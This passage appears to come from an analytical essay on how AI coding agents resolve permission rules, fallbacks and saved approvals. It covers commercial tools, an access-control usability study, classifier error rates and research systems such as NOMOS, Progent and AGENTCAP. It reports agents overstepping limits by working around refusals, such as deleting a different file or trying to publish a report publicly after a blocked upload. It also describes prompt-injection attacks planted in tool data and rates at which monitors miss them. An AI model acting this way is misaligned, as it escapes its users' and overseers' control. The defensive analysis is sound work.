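Claude Code limits which tools that don't exist yet an allow rule can cover. A deny or ask rule can use `*` to cover every tool, or `mcp__*` to cover every tool from every MCP server. An allow rule can use a wildcard in a tool's name only after it names a specific server the user configured, as in `mcp__github__get_*`. Claude Code skips an allow rule for `*`, `B*` or `mcp__*`.

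This follows the same reasoning as fail-safe defaults. If a deny wildcard blocks a tool its author didn't anticipate, the user sees that the tool is missing and can fix the rule. If Claude Code accepted `mcp__*` as an allow rule, a user who wrote it for a calendar server would also approve the tools of a database server connected a month later. Someone who wants every tool to run has to select a permission mode that allows it.

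The protection covers only the server's name. A rule for `mcp__github__get_*` still depends on the server's developer using names that begin with "get" only for read-only tools.

### The fallbacks that products ship with

When no rule matches a call, the software can run it, run it in a sandbox, refuse it, ask a person, or send it to a classifier, another model that judges whether the call is acceptable. Most products use more than one of these options.

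Docker's agent first labels each unmatched call. A call is safe if it uses a listed command such as `ls` or a tool marked as read-only, and destructive if it resembles `rm -rf`. Everything else is unknown. The four safety modes treat these labels as follows:

| Mode | Safe | Destructive | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | ask | ask | ask |
| Balanced | allow | ask | ask |
| Restricted | allow | deny | deny |
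| Autonomous | allow | allow | allow |

Every mode treats unknown calls the same as destructive ones. Gaps in the list of destructive commands therefore don't change any result, but a command wrongly listed as safe can run. If nobody selects a mode, read-only tools run and Docker's agent asks about the rest.

An agent's author can also set the fallback by choosing a mode in the agent's configuration file, which users often download. Docker applies the author's choice only when the user hasn't made one. If the author chooses autonomous mode, a user who has never touched the setting could start a downloaded agent that runs every unmatched call without a prompt.

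In OpenCode, the fallback alone can be a misleading guide to what an agent may do. The evaluator asks the user for approval when no rule matches, but this fallback seldom applies because each agent ships with its own rules. The "build" agent's rules allow most actions and require approval for `.env` files and folders outside the project. With R0 deleted, those rules would normally let `terraform apply` run. The "explore" agent's rules deny everything except reading, searching and fetching pages.

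Gemini CLI also writes its defaults as rules, in its lowest tier. These rules allow read-only tools and require the user's approval for tools that write, including the shell. In a session without a user, Gemini CLI denies any call that would need approval. OpenCode does the same in unattended runs unless the user starts it with an option that approves every request.

Zed ships with "confirm" as its global default, but a user can override it for one tool without opening the settings. If the user answers a prompt with "always" for the terminal as a whole, Zed sets the terminal's default to allow and approves every future shell command that no pattern covers.

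Codex keeps an unmatched command in its sandbox because no rule allows the command to run outside it. When a command needs to leave the sandbox, Codex may ask for approval and propose a new rule at the same time. OpenAI tells users to review the rule's proposed prefix carefully before accepting it.

Claude Code's fallback depends on the permission mode. These are the results for C4 if no rule covers it:

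| Claude Code's mode | `terraform apply` |
|---|---|
| Manual | asks the user |
| Accept edits | asks, because this mode approves only file operations |
| Don't ask | denies |
| Auto | refers the call to a classifier |
| Bypass permissions | runs |

Even "don't ask" does not deny every unmatched call. It refuses calls that would otherwise cause a prompt, but still allows file reads in the project and a fixed list of read-only commands. An application built with Anthropic's software development kit also denies unmatched calls in the default mode if its developer has provided no way to ask anyone for approval.

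In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users who had answered permission prompts themselves now have a classifier do it. Whether this makes them safer depends on how well they were judging the prompts.

### An illustration with 200 calls

Suppose an agent makes 200 calls that no rule matches, of which 4 would do harm and 196 would be useful. Default-allow runs all 200, including the harmful ones. Default-deny blocks the 4 harmful calls, but it also blocks the 196 useful ones.

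The result of asking depends on two rates. Let p be the share of harmful calls that the person approves and q the share of useful calls that they approve. Then

harmful calls that run = 4p, and useful calls stopped = 196(1 − q).

A person who clicks without reading might approve 97% of everything, so that p = q = 0.97.

| Fallback | Harmful calls that run | Useful calls stopped | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
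| Allow | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Deny | 0 | 196 | 0 |
| Ask, with 97% approved at random | 3.88 | 5.88 | 200 |
| Ask, with every call judged correctly | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Default-deny stops 49 useful calls for every harmful one. The careless reviewer stops useful and harmful calls in the same ratio (5.88 / 0.12 = 49), but stops far fewer calls and has to answer 200 prompts. Asking a person is worthwhile only if they are more likely to refuse a harmful call than a useful one.

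A high approval rate doesn't settle whether they are. A perfect reviewer would approve 196 of these 200 calls, or 98%.

### How carefully people read prompts

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who constantly click "approve" stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and the August announcement gives 97%. Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many users click by reflex, noting that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This comparison is suggestive at best, because plans may be wrong more often than commands are dangerous.

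An experiment in the same announcement is better evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a prepared test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

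The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier let through. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. Testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and developers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5% within a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

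Users also write rules that keep prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for the shell. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% with rules for interpreters, such as `python:*`, which allow nearly as much because a Python program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions. As users save more approvals, a system that falls back to asking can become default-allow over time.

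Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, which would leave 32 of the 200 in the illustration. Those 32 would mostly concern commands that need the network or files outside the project, where a person's review matters more. Anthropic hasn't shown that people read the remaining prompts more carefully. It found that experienced users approve calls automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works.

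### A classifier as the fallback

In auto mode, Claude Code still applies deny and ask rules first. Read-only tools and edits inside the project run without the classifier's review, but shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools generally go to it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, which might bias the classifier toward approval, and tool output, where an attacker could plant instructions.

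Each call first gets a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans towards blocking. If that judgment is to block, the classifier considers the call again, this time reasoning step by step. Anthropic measured the errors before and after this second look:

| Test set | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
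| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | attempt missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage keeps about eight harmless calls in every hundred from being blocked, but it more than doubles the share of dangerous calls that get through. By choosing it, Anthropic made a much smaller version of the trade a designer makes when moving from default-deny towards default-allow.

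The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. At the two-stage rates, 0.68 harmful calls in the illustration would run and 0.78 useful ones would be stopped, though unmatched calls may be harder to judge than the calls in these tests.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted apparent consent without checking whether it covered the action. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed changes, hasn't asked it to overwrite the project's shared history.

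Other tests gave lower miss rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also compared manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of the manual-approval sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model did the grading.

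The classifier's standard instructions cover much of the running example without any rules. They tell it to block direct pushes to the main branch and deployments to production, and to allow pushes to the session's working branch. The classifier would probably block C2 unless the user had asked for that push, allow C3 if the session was working on the documentation branch, and block C4 if the command changed a production system. A user who relies on these instructions gets the effect of R2 and R3 without writing them, but loses the certainty of a rule.

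A call that matches an allow rule can still skip the classifier. Auto mode therefore suspends allow rules that would permit arbitrary code execution, such as `python:*`, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

### Missing facts inside a rule

Some rules depend on a fact that the software may not have, such as whether a customer has confirmed a cancellation. Whoever writes such a rule must again choose whether to allow or deny the action by default, this time for when the fact is missing.

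Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a program that turns a company's written policy into rules and checks every tool call against them. Some of its rules are prohibitions, which block a call while a condition holds. Others are preconditions, which block a call until a condition holds. An author could write the requirement for confirmation either way:

| What the software has recorded | "Block while unconfirmed" | "Block until confirmed" |
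|---|---|---|
| The customer confirmed | runs | runs |
| The customer did not confirm | blocked | blocked |
| Nothing | runs | blocked |

The two versions differ only when the fact is missing. NOMOS therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization. It takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't satisfy the rule just by saying that the customer agreed.

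Claude Code's deny rules on tool parameters, like other prohibitions, can miss cases they don't name. A rule can deny subagents that use a particular model, but it never matches a call that leaves the model unspecified, even if the call would end up using that model.

Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on simulated customer service. They used a separate set of hand-written rules to judge which of the agent's changes to bookings and orders broke the company's policy.

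| | Without NOMOS | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Retail: changes that broke policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant. If one "yes" from the customer can count as approval for several announced changes, the violation rates without NOMOS fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, but NOMOS is still a large improvement.

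NOMOS is default-allow, meaning it allows any call that none of its rules blocks. Of the 40 remaining violations in retail, 21 involved two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule. Preconditions, which protect against missing facts, don't help when the rule itself is missing.

The program also produced rules that could never take effect. In a simulated Slack workspace, one rule was meant to block messages to unknown recipients. It checked a field called "recipient", which several of the tools it covered didn't have, so it never matched calls to those tools. Of 105 attempts to hijack the agent with planted text, 15 succeeded, all through calls that this rule should have blocked.

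Yu and colleagues then added a check that applied the rule to the fields those tools do have, and no attack succeeded. But the agent completed only 14.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 57.1%, while an agent without any rules completed 90.5%. The corrected rule stopped the agent from writing to any person, channel or address that the user hadn't named, and much of the work in Slack involves names that the agent finds by reading messages. In a travel-booking simulation, where users mostly say what they want booked, NOMOS lowered completion only from 75% to 70%. Yu and colleagues wrote the policies for both simulations knowing what the attacks would try to do, so a policy written without that knowledge may not block attacks as well.

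### Stalled work and disabled checks

The Slack result is the obvious case against strict denial, because an agent that completes one task in seven is hardly worth running. The case for fail-safe defaults also depends on people correcting the rule when they notice a mistaken refusal. A Claude Code user can instead switch to bypass mode, which takes less effort and removes nearly all the other checks. Anthropic says that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypass mode.

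The illustration gives a rough idea of how much bypassing would cancel the benefit of default-deny. A classifier that misses 17% of the 4 harmful calls lets through 0.68. Default-deny lets through more than that if users bypass it in more than 17% of sessions, assuming harmful calls are spread evenly across sessions and nobody bypasses the classifier. A quarter of Claude Code sessions already started in bypass mode when the usual alternative was only to answer permission prompts.

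Unlike a packet that a router drops, an agent can also respond to a refusal by doing something worse. In one test, a user asked an agent to delete file 11, and NOMOS refused the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1, which NOMOS permitted because the user's request happened to contain the number 1 in a numbered list. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

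A designer can reduce these problems by telling the agent why its request was refused. In the NOMOS airline test, the software refused 226 attempted changes and named the rule and the policy clause behind it each time. The agent completed at least as many tasks as before, and many of the refused changes would have made the task fail anyway. Claude Code also returns the classifier's reason and tells the agent to look for a safer method, not a way around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present.

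Administrators can also disable bypass mode in settings that users can't override. This keeps the checks in place but doesn't help users whose work has stalled, and they may switch to another tool.

Strict denial is easiest to defend when an agent runs unattended. Nobody is there to answer a prompt, so an unmatched call must be either run or refused. Unattended work is also more predictable. A nightly job that runs a project's tests needs only a few commands, which its author can list and try out beforehand, and a mistaken refusal shows up as a failed job in the morning. Docker's restricted mode and Claude Code's "don't ask" mode are meant for unattended runs like this.

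## How accurately people write rules under each ordering

An ordering can work as documented and still produce the wrong result if people misjudge how their rules combine. In 2009, Reeder and colleagues compared how accurately 54 people set file permissions under two ways of resolving conflicts between rules. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues published the results again in a 2011 conference paper, *More than skin deep*.

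### Windows' mixed method and the alternative

A Windows file permission names a user or group, a file or folder, an action such as reading, and either allow or deny. When two rules conflict, Windows sometimes applies the more specific one and sometimes the one that denies access. Reeder and colleagues compared this with their own proposal, in which the more specific rule wins and the deny rule wins if specificity doesn't settle the conflict.

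| How the conflicting rules differ | Windows | Specificity first |
|---|---|---|
| One covers a folder, the other a file in it | the file's rule wins | the file's rule wins |
| One covers a group, the other a member of it | deny wins | the member's rule wins |
| They cover two groups that share a member | deny wins | deny wins |
| One is narrower about the person, the other about the file | the file's rule wins | deny wins |

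Windows' method is therefore not strictest-wins, because a rule that allows a file can override a rule that denies its folder.

The experiment also varied the interface. The standard Windows dialog lists rules, and users must click three times to see the resulting permissions. The researchers' own interface, the Expandable Grid, shows users along one side and files along the other, with green and red squares for the resulting permissions. Clicking a square adds a rule. Eighteen people used the grid with specificity first, 18 used the grid with Windows' method, and 18 used the Windows dialog with Windows' method. The researchers couldn't feasibly build the fourth combination, the Windows dialog with specificity first.

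All the participants were students in technical subjects who had never worked as system administrators. They played a teaching assistant looking after a music department's file server, with about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. In ten minutes of training, they were told that rules combine, but not how. An answer counted as correct only if the final permissions met the stated goal without unnecessary changes.

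### The Jana and Lance tasks

Jana, another teaching assistant, can't open a handout she needs to update. She belongs to two groups, one with a rule that allows access to the file and one with a rule that denies it. Both methods deny her access.

The obvious fix is a new rule that allows Jana herself to read and change the file. This works with specificity first, because a rule for one person is narrower than a rule for a group. With Windows' method, the group's deny rule still takes precedence. The participant has to delete that rule, which may open the file to other members, or remove Jana from the group, which may change her access to other files. Many people using the Windows dialog added the rule for Jana and wrongly assumed they had finished. In the grid, the squares stayed red even after a participant clicked them.

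In the Lance task, participants must take away Lance's ability to open anything in a course's Admin folder, because he is leaving his post as a head teaching assistant for 2008.

1. At the start, one rule denies Lance the Admin folder. Another allows the 2007 head assistants, who include him, to read the gradebook inside it. A third denies the gradebook to the 2008 head assistants.
2. The participant removes Lance from the 2008 group, as instructed, so that group's deny rule no longer applies to him.
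3. Two rules remain in conflict over the gradebook. The deny rule is narrower about the person, and the allow rule is narrower about the file.
4. Windows follows the rule for the file, so Lance can now read the gradebook. Specificity first can't rank the two rules, so it denies access, and the task is complete.

With Windows' method, participants had to notice that an ordinary change of group had made a file accessible, and then add another deny rule. Nobody using the Windows dialog completed this task correctly.

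### Accuracy by task

The other four tasks were variations on these conflicts. Charles joins a group that is not allowed to read certain files, but he should keep his own access to them. Kent, a demoted assistant, joins a similar group and should lose his access. Adria's task has the same structure as Lance's with the opposite goal, and Pablo's is a second version of Jana's.

| Task | Goal | Method that gives this result unaided | Grid, specificity first | Grid, Windows' method | Windows dialog and method |
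|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | allow | specificity first | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Kent | deny | Windows | 50% | 88% | 78% |
| Lance | deny | specificity first | 94% | 39% | 0% |
| Adria | allow | Windows | 61% | 83% | 39% |
| Jana | allow | neither | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| Pablo | allow | neither | 72% | 22% | 39% |
| All six | | | 70% | 42% | 33% |

Within the grid, the two methods differed significantly in every task except Adria's. The largest gap was 78 percentage points, in Jana's task. Windows' method did better in Kent's and Adria's tasks.

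Reeder and colleagues explain the Charles, Kent and Lance results by saying that people do better when the method gives the result they want by default. No method can always do this, because it has no information about what the rule's author intends. They argue that specificity first is still better overall because its mistakes are easier to fix.

In tasks where a method started with the wrong result, grid users succeeded on average 68% of the time with specificity first and about 20% with Windows' method. In tasks where it started with the right result, they succeeded 75% of the time with specificity first and about 86% with Windows' method. On these numbers, Windows' method would do as well overall only if it started with the right result in roughly three-quarters of all tasks, or more. The researchers had no data on how often each kind of task arises in practice.

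The grid didn't make up for the problems with Windows' conflict method. Under that method, switching from the dialog to the grid raised overall accuracy from 33% to 42%, while keeping the grid and changing the method raised it from 42% to 70%. In Jana's and Pablo's tasks, people using Windows' method did worse with the grid than with the dialog.

### What carries over to agent rules

Jana's task closely resembles the problem of R3 in the running example. A user who wants one exception to a ban writes a narrow allow rule, but under strictest-wins the ban still applies. Agent users may notice this sooner than the students did, because the agent's next attempt fails.

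However, the experiment didn't test strictest-wins. After the requested group changes, that ordering would have denied access in all six tasks. This is correct for Kent and Lance but wrong for the other four, where the goal was to give or keep access, so the mix of tasks would have put strictest-wins at a disadvantage. An operator who mainly wants to keep an agent away from certain things has more tasks like Kent's and Lance's.

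The scoring also treated every error alike. Charles can complain if he loses access to some song lyrics, but perhaps nobody finds out if Kent keeps access to the gradebook. Kent's task was the one in which the specificity-first ordering did significantly worse, and only half of the people using that ordering got it right. Reeder and colleagues call this a slight security risk, partly because the grid makes unwanted access visible. But an agent's settings file is a list of text patterns, and no grid could show every command a model might write.

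The researchers gave participants a goal to express as rules, and participants had the authority to change any rule. The experiment measured whether they expressed that goal correctly, not whether their rules would stop a hostile or mistaken request. An administrator who writes a ban to bind other people intends exceptions to be hard to add. The files in the experiment also formed a strict tree, whereas two shell command patterns can overlap without either containing the other.

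The participants' only task was to set permissions, whereas agent users usually write rules in the middle of other work. *Studying Access-control Usability in the Lab*, by Vaniea, Bauer and colleagues, describes four studies in which people had another main task. Methodological problems affected the results of all four.

Ordered lists, which firewalls commonly use, were not tested. Reeder and colleagues cite programs that search firewall rules for conflicts and other anomalies, but these don't show how accurately people write ordered rules. A last-match list shares one advantage of specificity first, since Jana's repair would work because a new rule at the end always takes effect. But the new rule could override an earlier ban that its author had forgotten.

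### People setting permissions for agents

More recent studies of agent users show which rules people choose, but don't compare orderings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of the assigned task and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

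One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model approved eight routine actions and left the rest for the participants to decide. Members of the third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Decided every action | Model screened first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
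| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved, when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, though only their difference from the group that decided everything remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. They blocked fewer mainly because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved most of what the assistant asked for. Both actions that read private information were unrequested, so choosing "never" for that category would not have blocked anything the participants had requested. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for it, and 23 chose "ask".

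We can't tell from the experiment why rule writers approved more. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Each action fell under at most one rule, so no rules conflicted and any ordering would have produced the same results. A better ordering doesn't help a user whose rules are nearly all "ask".

Developers often write restrictions in places the permission software never reads, such as `CLAUDE.md`, a file of plain-language instructions that Claude Code gives to the model. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) extracted 870 security rules from 481 public files of this kind. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching built-in control in Claude Code, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule's wording. For example, a deny rule can block the command in "Never run npm publish", but "Never put customer secrets in logs" has no matching control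 because no pattern can recognise every secret.

In files that a person also read in full, the extraction found about two-thirds of the eligible rules, so the percentages describe only the rules it captured. They also count controls that exist even if the developer had not set them. Still, most of these restrictions depend on the model's interpretation unless someone writes extra code, and the order in which Claude Code checks its permission rules does not affect them.

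*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a user study in which people granted agents more access than necessary, a long-standing problem with permission systems. They became less willing to grant access after the agent made mistakes. A permission saved before a mistake stays in force unless the user removes it.

### Rules saved from a prompt

Users create many agent rules by clicking "don't ask again" in the middle of another task. The software sets the rule's pattern, and the user accepts it.

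If a user approves `git status && npm test` in Claude Code and chooses to save a rule, the rule covers only `npm test`, because `git status` needs no approval. Anthropic explains that Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part of a joined command that needs approval, up to five rules. The agent can then run `npm test` alone or after a different command without a new prompt. A permanently saved shell rule normally applies to the whole repository in later sessions, whereas approval for editing files ends with the session. Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

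Codex saves approved commands in a rules file in the user's home folder, so an approval given in one project can apply in others. When Codex proposes a command prefix for approval, a shorter prefix allows more commands. For example, `gh pr view` covers looking at proposed changes on GitHub, while `gh pr` would also cover merging them. Rule authors can attach examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, which Codex checks when it loads the file. A user who lists `gh pr merge` as a command that shouldn't match would catch the broader prefix.

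OpenCode's preview documentation warns that a saved pattern may be broader than the request on the screen. The proposed pattern is the exact text for shell commands, but `*` for several other tools. A user who thinks they are approving one request can therefore approve every later use of that tool in the project.

Approvals for a whole tool cause the same problem with MCP servers. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe a user who lets an agent search a sales folder for prices and chooses "Always Allow" to avoid more prompts. The agent later searches the user's home folder with the same tool, and no prompt appears. Their software, ConLeash, offers narrower choices such as "this folder only". In a study, 16 participants chose these limited permanent approvals 3.5 times as often as they chose whole-tool approvals in the ordinary interface. Each approval covered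 less, but people granted more of them, so they may not have granted less access overall.

### How far an over-broad approval spreads

Suppose a user has a deny rule for `git push *` and an ask rule for `git reset *`, with ask as the fallback. While doing harmless work, the user accepts a suggestion to allow `git *`. The table includes `git clean -f`, which deletes files that git isn't tracking. Neither of the user's earlier rules covers it.

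| Ordering | `git push origin main` | `git reset --hard` | `git clean -f` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most specific wins | deny | ask | allow |
| Strictest wins | deny | ask | allow |
| Last match wins, approval added at the end | allow | allow | allow |
| The same, but configured denials always hold | deny | allow | allow |

Saving an approval is most dangerous in a plain last-match list, because the newest rule overrides any earlier rule it conflicts with. OpenCode prevents the worst result by protecting configured deny rules, but it documents no such protection for ask rules. With priority numbers, the result depends on the number the software gives the saved rule.

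Most-specific-wins and strictest-wins look equally safe here only because the approval is broader than the rules it conflicts with. If the user had saved `git push origin *` instead, the push to main would run under most-specific-wins but not under strictest-wins. Most-specific-wins therefore limits broad, careless approvals but lets precise ones override the rules they conflict with.

None of the orderings stops `git clean -f`, because the saved approval is the only rule that matches it. The only protection is to narrow that approval, let it expire or remove it.

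How easily users can remove an approval varies by product. Claude Code lists every rule with the file it came from, and a deletion takes effect from the next tool call. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 research proposals and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, two of them only between sessions. When they tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in May and June 2026, they found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder.

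Saved rules also tend to be allow rules. At Claude Code's standard shell prompt and in OpenCode, a user can save an approval, sometimes permanently, but not a refusal, so a user who refuses ten pushes still has no deny rule.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that permission decisions depended on the task, the risk, the environment and how well the person knew the agent. They recommend that software not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, and that it let users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. A saved deny rule would let users refuse a whole approach, and under strictest-wins it would still apply if they later approved something too broad.

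## What rules on single calls miss, and what research systems add

A call can match a narrow allow rule and still be wrong, because whether it is acceptable may depend on facts that its text doesn't contain. Suppose an agent may read a company's private reports and may send messages. A user asks it to send Alice the public part of one report, once. The agent prepares a file and requests this call:

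`send_message alice@example.org summary.txt`

| What matters | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The user asked the agent to write to Alice | The user asked it to write to Bob |
| Where the file came from | It holds only the report's public fields | The agent copied the whole report into it |
| Where the address came from | The company directory lists it for Alice | Only a web page gave it, and it belongs to a stranger |
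| Earlier calls | This is the first message | The agent has already sent the message |

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) use a task like this in *Agenra* to explain why an agent's permissions may need to depend on more than the call itself.

### Two sends with the same text

Let R(c) again be the set of rules that match a call c. Software that judges one call at a time finds R(c) from the call's text, then applies its ordering or its fallback. For a fixed set of rules, two calls with the same text must get the same result:

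c₁ = c₂ ⟹ R(c₁) = R(c₂) ⟹ result(c₁) = result(c₂).

Adding a narrower rule, reversing the list or changing the fallback affects both sends in the same way. The software can run both, block both or ask a person about both. The person may know which one is right, but a prompt that shows only the command doesn't reveal what `summary.txt` contains.

Often the text of the two calls does differ, but nobody could have written the difference into a rule beforehand. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The notice raises the rent by 100, so the agent has to change scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. In the same file, an attacker has planted an instruction to redirect payment 6 to their own account. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule on the tool's name treats them alike. A rule that allows only the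 correct change has to contain the new amount, which the agent gets from the notice.

### Progent: a policy written for each task

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules when the user makes a request. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, with conditions on its arguments. Forbid rules take precedence over allow rules, as under strictest-wins. If no rule matches a call, Progent blocks it and returns an explanation to the agent.

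The policy can change as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account's name, the model proposes limiting posts to that account.

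Progent treats these two updates differently. Write A(P) for the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, checks this condition. Limiting the Slack recipient passes the check, but adding new tools needs approval, either from a person or automatically through a setting. If planted text later leads the model to propose a rule that allows forwarding the inbox, that rule also needs approval.

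For the report, Progent could allow messages only to the address that the directory returned. But it doesn't track what `summary.txt` contains or count messages. It also considers updating its rules only after a call that may have brought in relevant information. Shi and colleagues don't count sending email as such a call, so the permission to write to Alice would normally remain after the first message.

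An organisation can give fixed rules priority over the generated ones. Progent applies the generated policy only when no fixed rule matches, so a fixed prohibition always holds. Shi and colleagues state that the combined policy never allows a call outside A(P) for the fixed policy P. Their algorithm doesn't guarantee this, because a generated rule can allow a call that no fixed rule matches.

### Agenra: origins and counts

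Agenra records every value that a tool returns, along with the tool that produced it, the earlier values that tool used, and a label for how sensitive the value is. The agent refers to stored values instead of retyping them, so it can't submit the private report while claiming to send the summary. If a tool combines several values, the result normally takes the highest sensitivity among them. Only designated tools can lower the sensitivity, such as one that extracts a report's public fields.

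Before the report task begins, the application sets these conditions for sending a message:

- The contents have the label "Public".
- The tool that selects public fields produced the body.
- The recipient is the address from a specified directory lookup.
- Both the user's list of permissions and the application's list still have a send left.

These conditions distinguish the sends in the table at the start of this section if the application has interpreted the user's request correctly. Agenra denies any call that no permission covers. It deducts a use before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails, because a message may have been sent despite the error. The application can also require a person to approve one exact call, and the agent can use that approval only once.

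Counts create a new problem with rule order. Agenra uses the first matching permission that has uses left. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of file B, and the next allows a single deletion of file A. The agent can delete A and then B. Now somebody widens the first permission to cover either file:

| Calls, in order | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| delete A, delete B | both run | the second is blocked |
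| delete A, delete A | the second is blocked | both run |

Deleting A now uses up the wider permission, leaving none for B. Without counts, widening an allow rule under strictest-wins can't block a call that used to run. Here, widening the rule breaks a legitimate job and also allows A to be deleted twice.

Shivakumar and colleagues wrote a checker that certifies a change if every existing sequence of calls still works. They devised a set of 51 changes, and the checker certified all 21 that met this condition and none of the other 30. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sends from one to two breaks no existing sequence, but it lets the agent send the report twice if someone approves both messages.

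### AGENTCAP: permissions that expire

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives an agent no standing permission to use a tool. For each call, the agent requests a signed token and states a purpose, and a separate gateway checks the token before the tool runs. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

AGENTCAP issues the token only if the request passes seven checks in order:

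1. The agent isn't in a restricted state because of earlier refusals or anomalies.
2. The policy lists the tool.
3. Protected arguments, such as a payment's recipient, have support from a trusted source.
4. The policy permits the stated purpose for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds any permissions that this one requires, such as permission to check the balance.
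7. The new permission wouldn't complete a forbidden combination.

A tool that the policy doesn't mention fails the second check, so the default is to deny it. The third check rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted text, but accepts one that the user also named.

That check would stop the agent from sending the report to a stranger's address, but it doesn't test whether the attached file is secret. Stopping the agent from sending the whole report to Alice would require forbidding a combination of permissions, such as reading private data and sending messages outside the company. This would also stop the agent from sending her the public part while it holds permission to read the report. A token's budget of one call doesn't limit the agent to one message per task, because the agent can request another token.

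The trust score can turn one mistaken refusal into several. It starts at 0.8 by default, and each refusal removes 30% of it, so the first leaves 0.56. The sample rule for sending money requires at least 0.8. Each normal result closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 normal results in a row before it could send money again. If it keeps trying instead, two more refusals bring the score to 0.274, and AGENTCAP revokes all the agent's permissions.

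### MetaPermit: fixed rules over a model's description

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same short list of rules for every task. A language model reads the user's request, the tool's description, the proposed arguments and earlier tool results. It then answers five questions: whether the user wants an action, how clear the request is, how risky the action is, whether the tool serves the request and whether the arguments fit it. The first rule that matches the answers decides the call.

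| Rule | What the model concluded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user doesn't want an action | deny |
| 2 | The request is incomprehensible | deny |
| 3 | The tool doesn't serve the request | deny |
| 4 | The arguments don't fit the request | deny |
| 5 | The request is ambiguous and the risk is high | deny |
| 6 | The tool is helpful but not essential, and the risk is high | deny |
| 7 | The risk is low | allow |
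| 8 | The request is clear and the tool is essential or does exactly what the user asked | allow |
| 9 | Anything else | deny |

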